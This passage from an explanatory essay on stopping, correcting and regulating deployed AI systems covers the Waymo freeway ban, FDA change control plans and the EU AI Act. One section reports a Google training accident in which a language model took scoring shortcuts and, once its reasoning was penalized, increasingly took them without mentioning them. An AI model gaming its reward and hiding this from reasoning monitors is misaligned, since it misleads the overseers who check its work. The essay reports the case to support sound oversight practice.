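By contrast, a regulator did have that power on California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, and that the company paused freeway rides, filed a recall in June and resumed service later in the year. The fault came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury.

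California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports a spokesperson's statement that the incursions had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too, although the order applied only in California. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. For now, the only remedy is to keep them off freeways, though Waymo is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Before the department lifts the ban, it wants proof that the system can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

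It seems right to require only a reasonable suspicion of serious harm to stop a system, but evidence to restart it. In a hospital, any doctor should be able to disregard the AI for one patient, and a named person on every shift should be able to switch it off for all patients without asking the people who built or bought it. Someone else should decide when to switch it back on. A regulator also needs the power to switch a system off, because an operator loses money while its system is off and may wait too long.

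Stopping the cars also carries risk, because some people who can't take a Waymo will travel with a human driver, and human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile. A stop should therefore be as narrow as the fault allows. The freeway ban meets this standard because it left rides on ordinary streets running. The Austin demand was broader, covering more than eight hours of every school day. Sending the cars along routes with few bus stops during those hours might have removed most of the risk with less disruption.

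### When a correction hides the fault

A correction can also remove the sign of a fault while leaving much of the fault in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind, which Google reported in October 2026. During training, a language model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a good score without doing the task properly. Google penalized this, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

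The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

If those percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model discussed about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. After the penalty, it would have taken about 55, discussing 35 and leaving 20 unmentioned. The total would have fallen by about 45%, a real improvement, but the hidden shortcuts, which are the hardest to catch, would have almost doubled.

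Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy keeps shortcuts visible but doesn't remove them, so developers still have to find the tasks that reward shortcuts and correct how those tasks are scored.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose developers train a triage model not to mention patients' income in its explanations. The explanations may look faultless while the model still recommends fewer scans for poorer patients. An altered-case test would reveal this because it compares decisions rather than explanations. A team should check a correction with a measure that the correction didn't directly train the system to improve.

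### Rules on changing a system in use

US carmakers don't need a regulator's approval before they update driving software, and Waymo had installed its school-bus fix before it filed the recall. Medical device manufacturers, however, normally have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates but can delay the correction of a known fault.

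A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe each planned change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain a model on data from new patients every six months and release the result only if sensitivity doesn't fall in any listed group.

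These plans require manufacturers to write down their measures of success early, which is the first step of the release procedure. But they cover only changes that somebody foresaw. A plan for regular retraining wouldn't cover a new prediction target, such as illness instead of spending, and extending the device to a new use generally requires a new application.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, hiring, predicting reoffending and helping judges apply the law. The developer of a high-risk system must collect data on its performance throughout its use, and correct, withdraw or disable the system if it no longer meets the law's requirements. Hospitals and courts that use the system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its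 use and inform the developer and the authorities.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the national authority. They generally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For most medical devices, developers report harm to health under the existing device rules instead.

An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death, or to a breach of fundamental rights. A long series of near misses might never trigger a report, although near misses are often the best early warning. The school-bus violations injured nobody, so they wouldn't have qualified on grounds of physical harm. In any case, the Act leaves most rules for driverless cars to separate vehicle legislation.

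A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment of whether it complies with the law. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer specified in the first assessment are exempt, much like changes covered by the FDA's plans.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. The start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage and courts, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. On that timetable, a European hospital that corrects a triage system today has to rely mainly on existing medical-device law and its own procedures.
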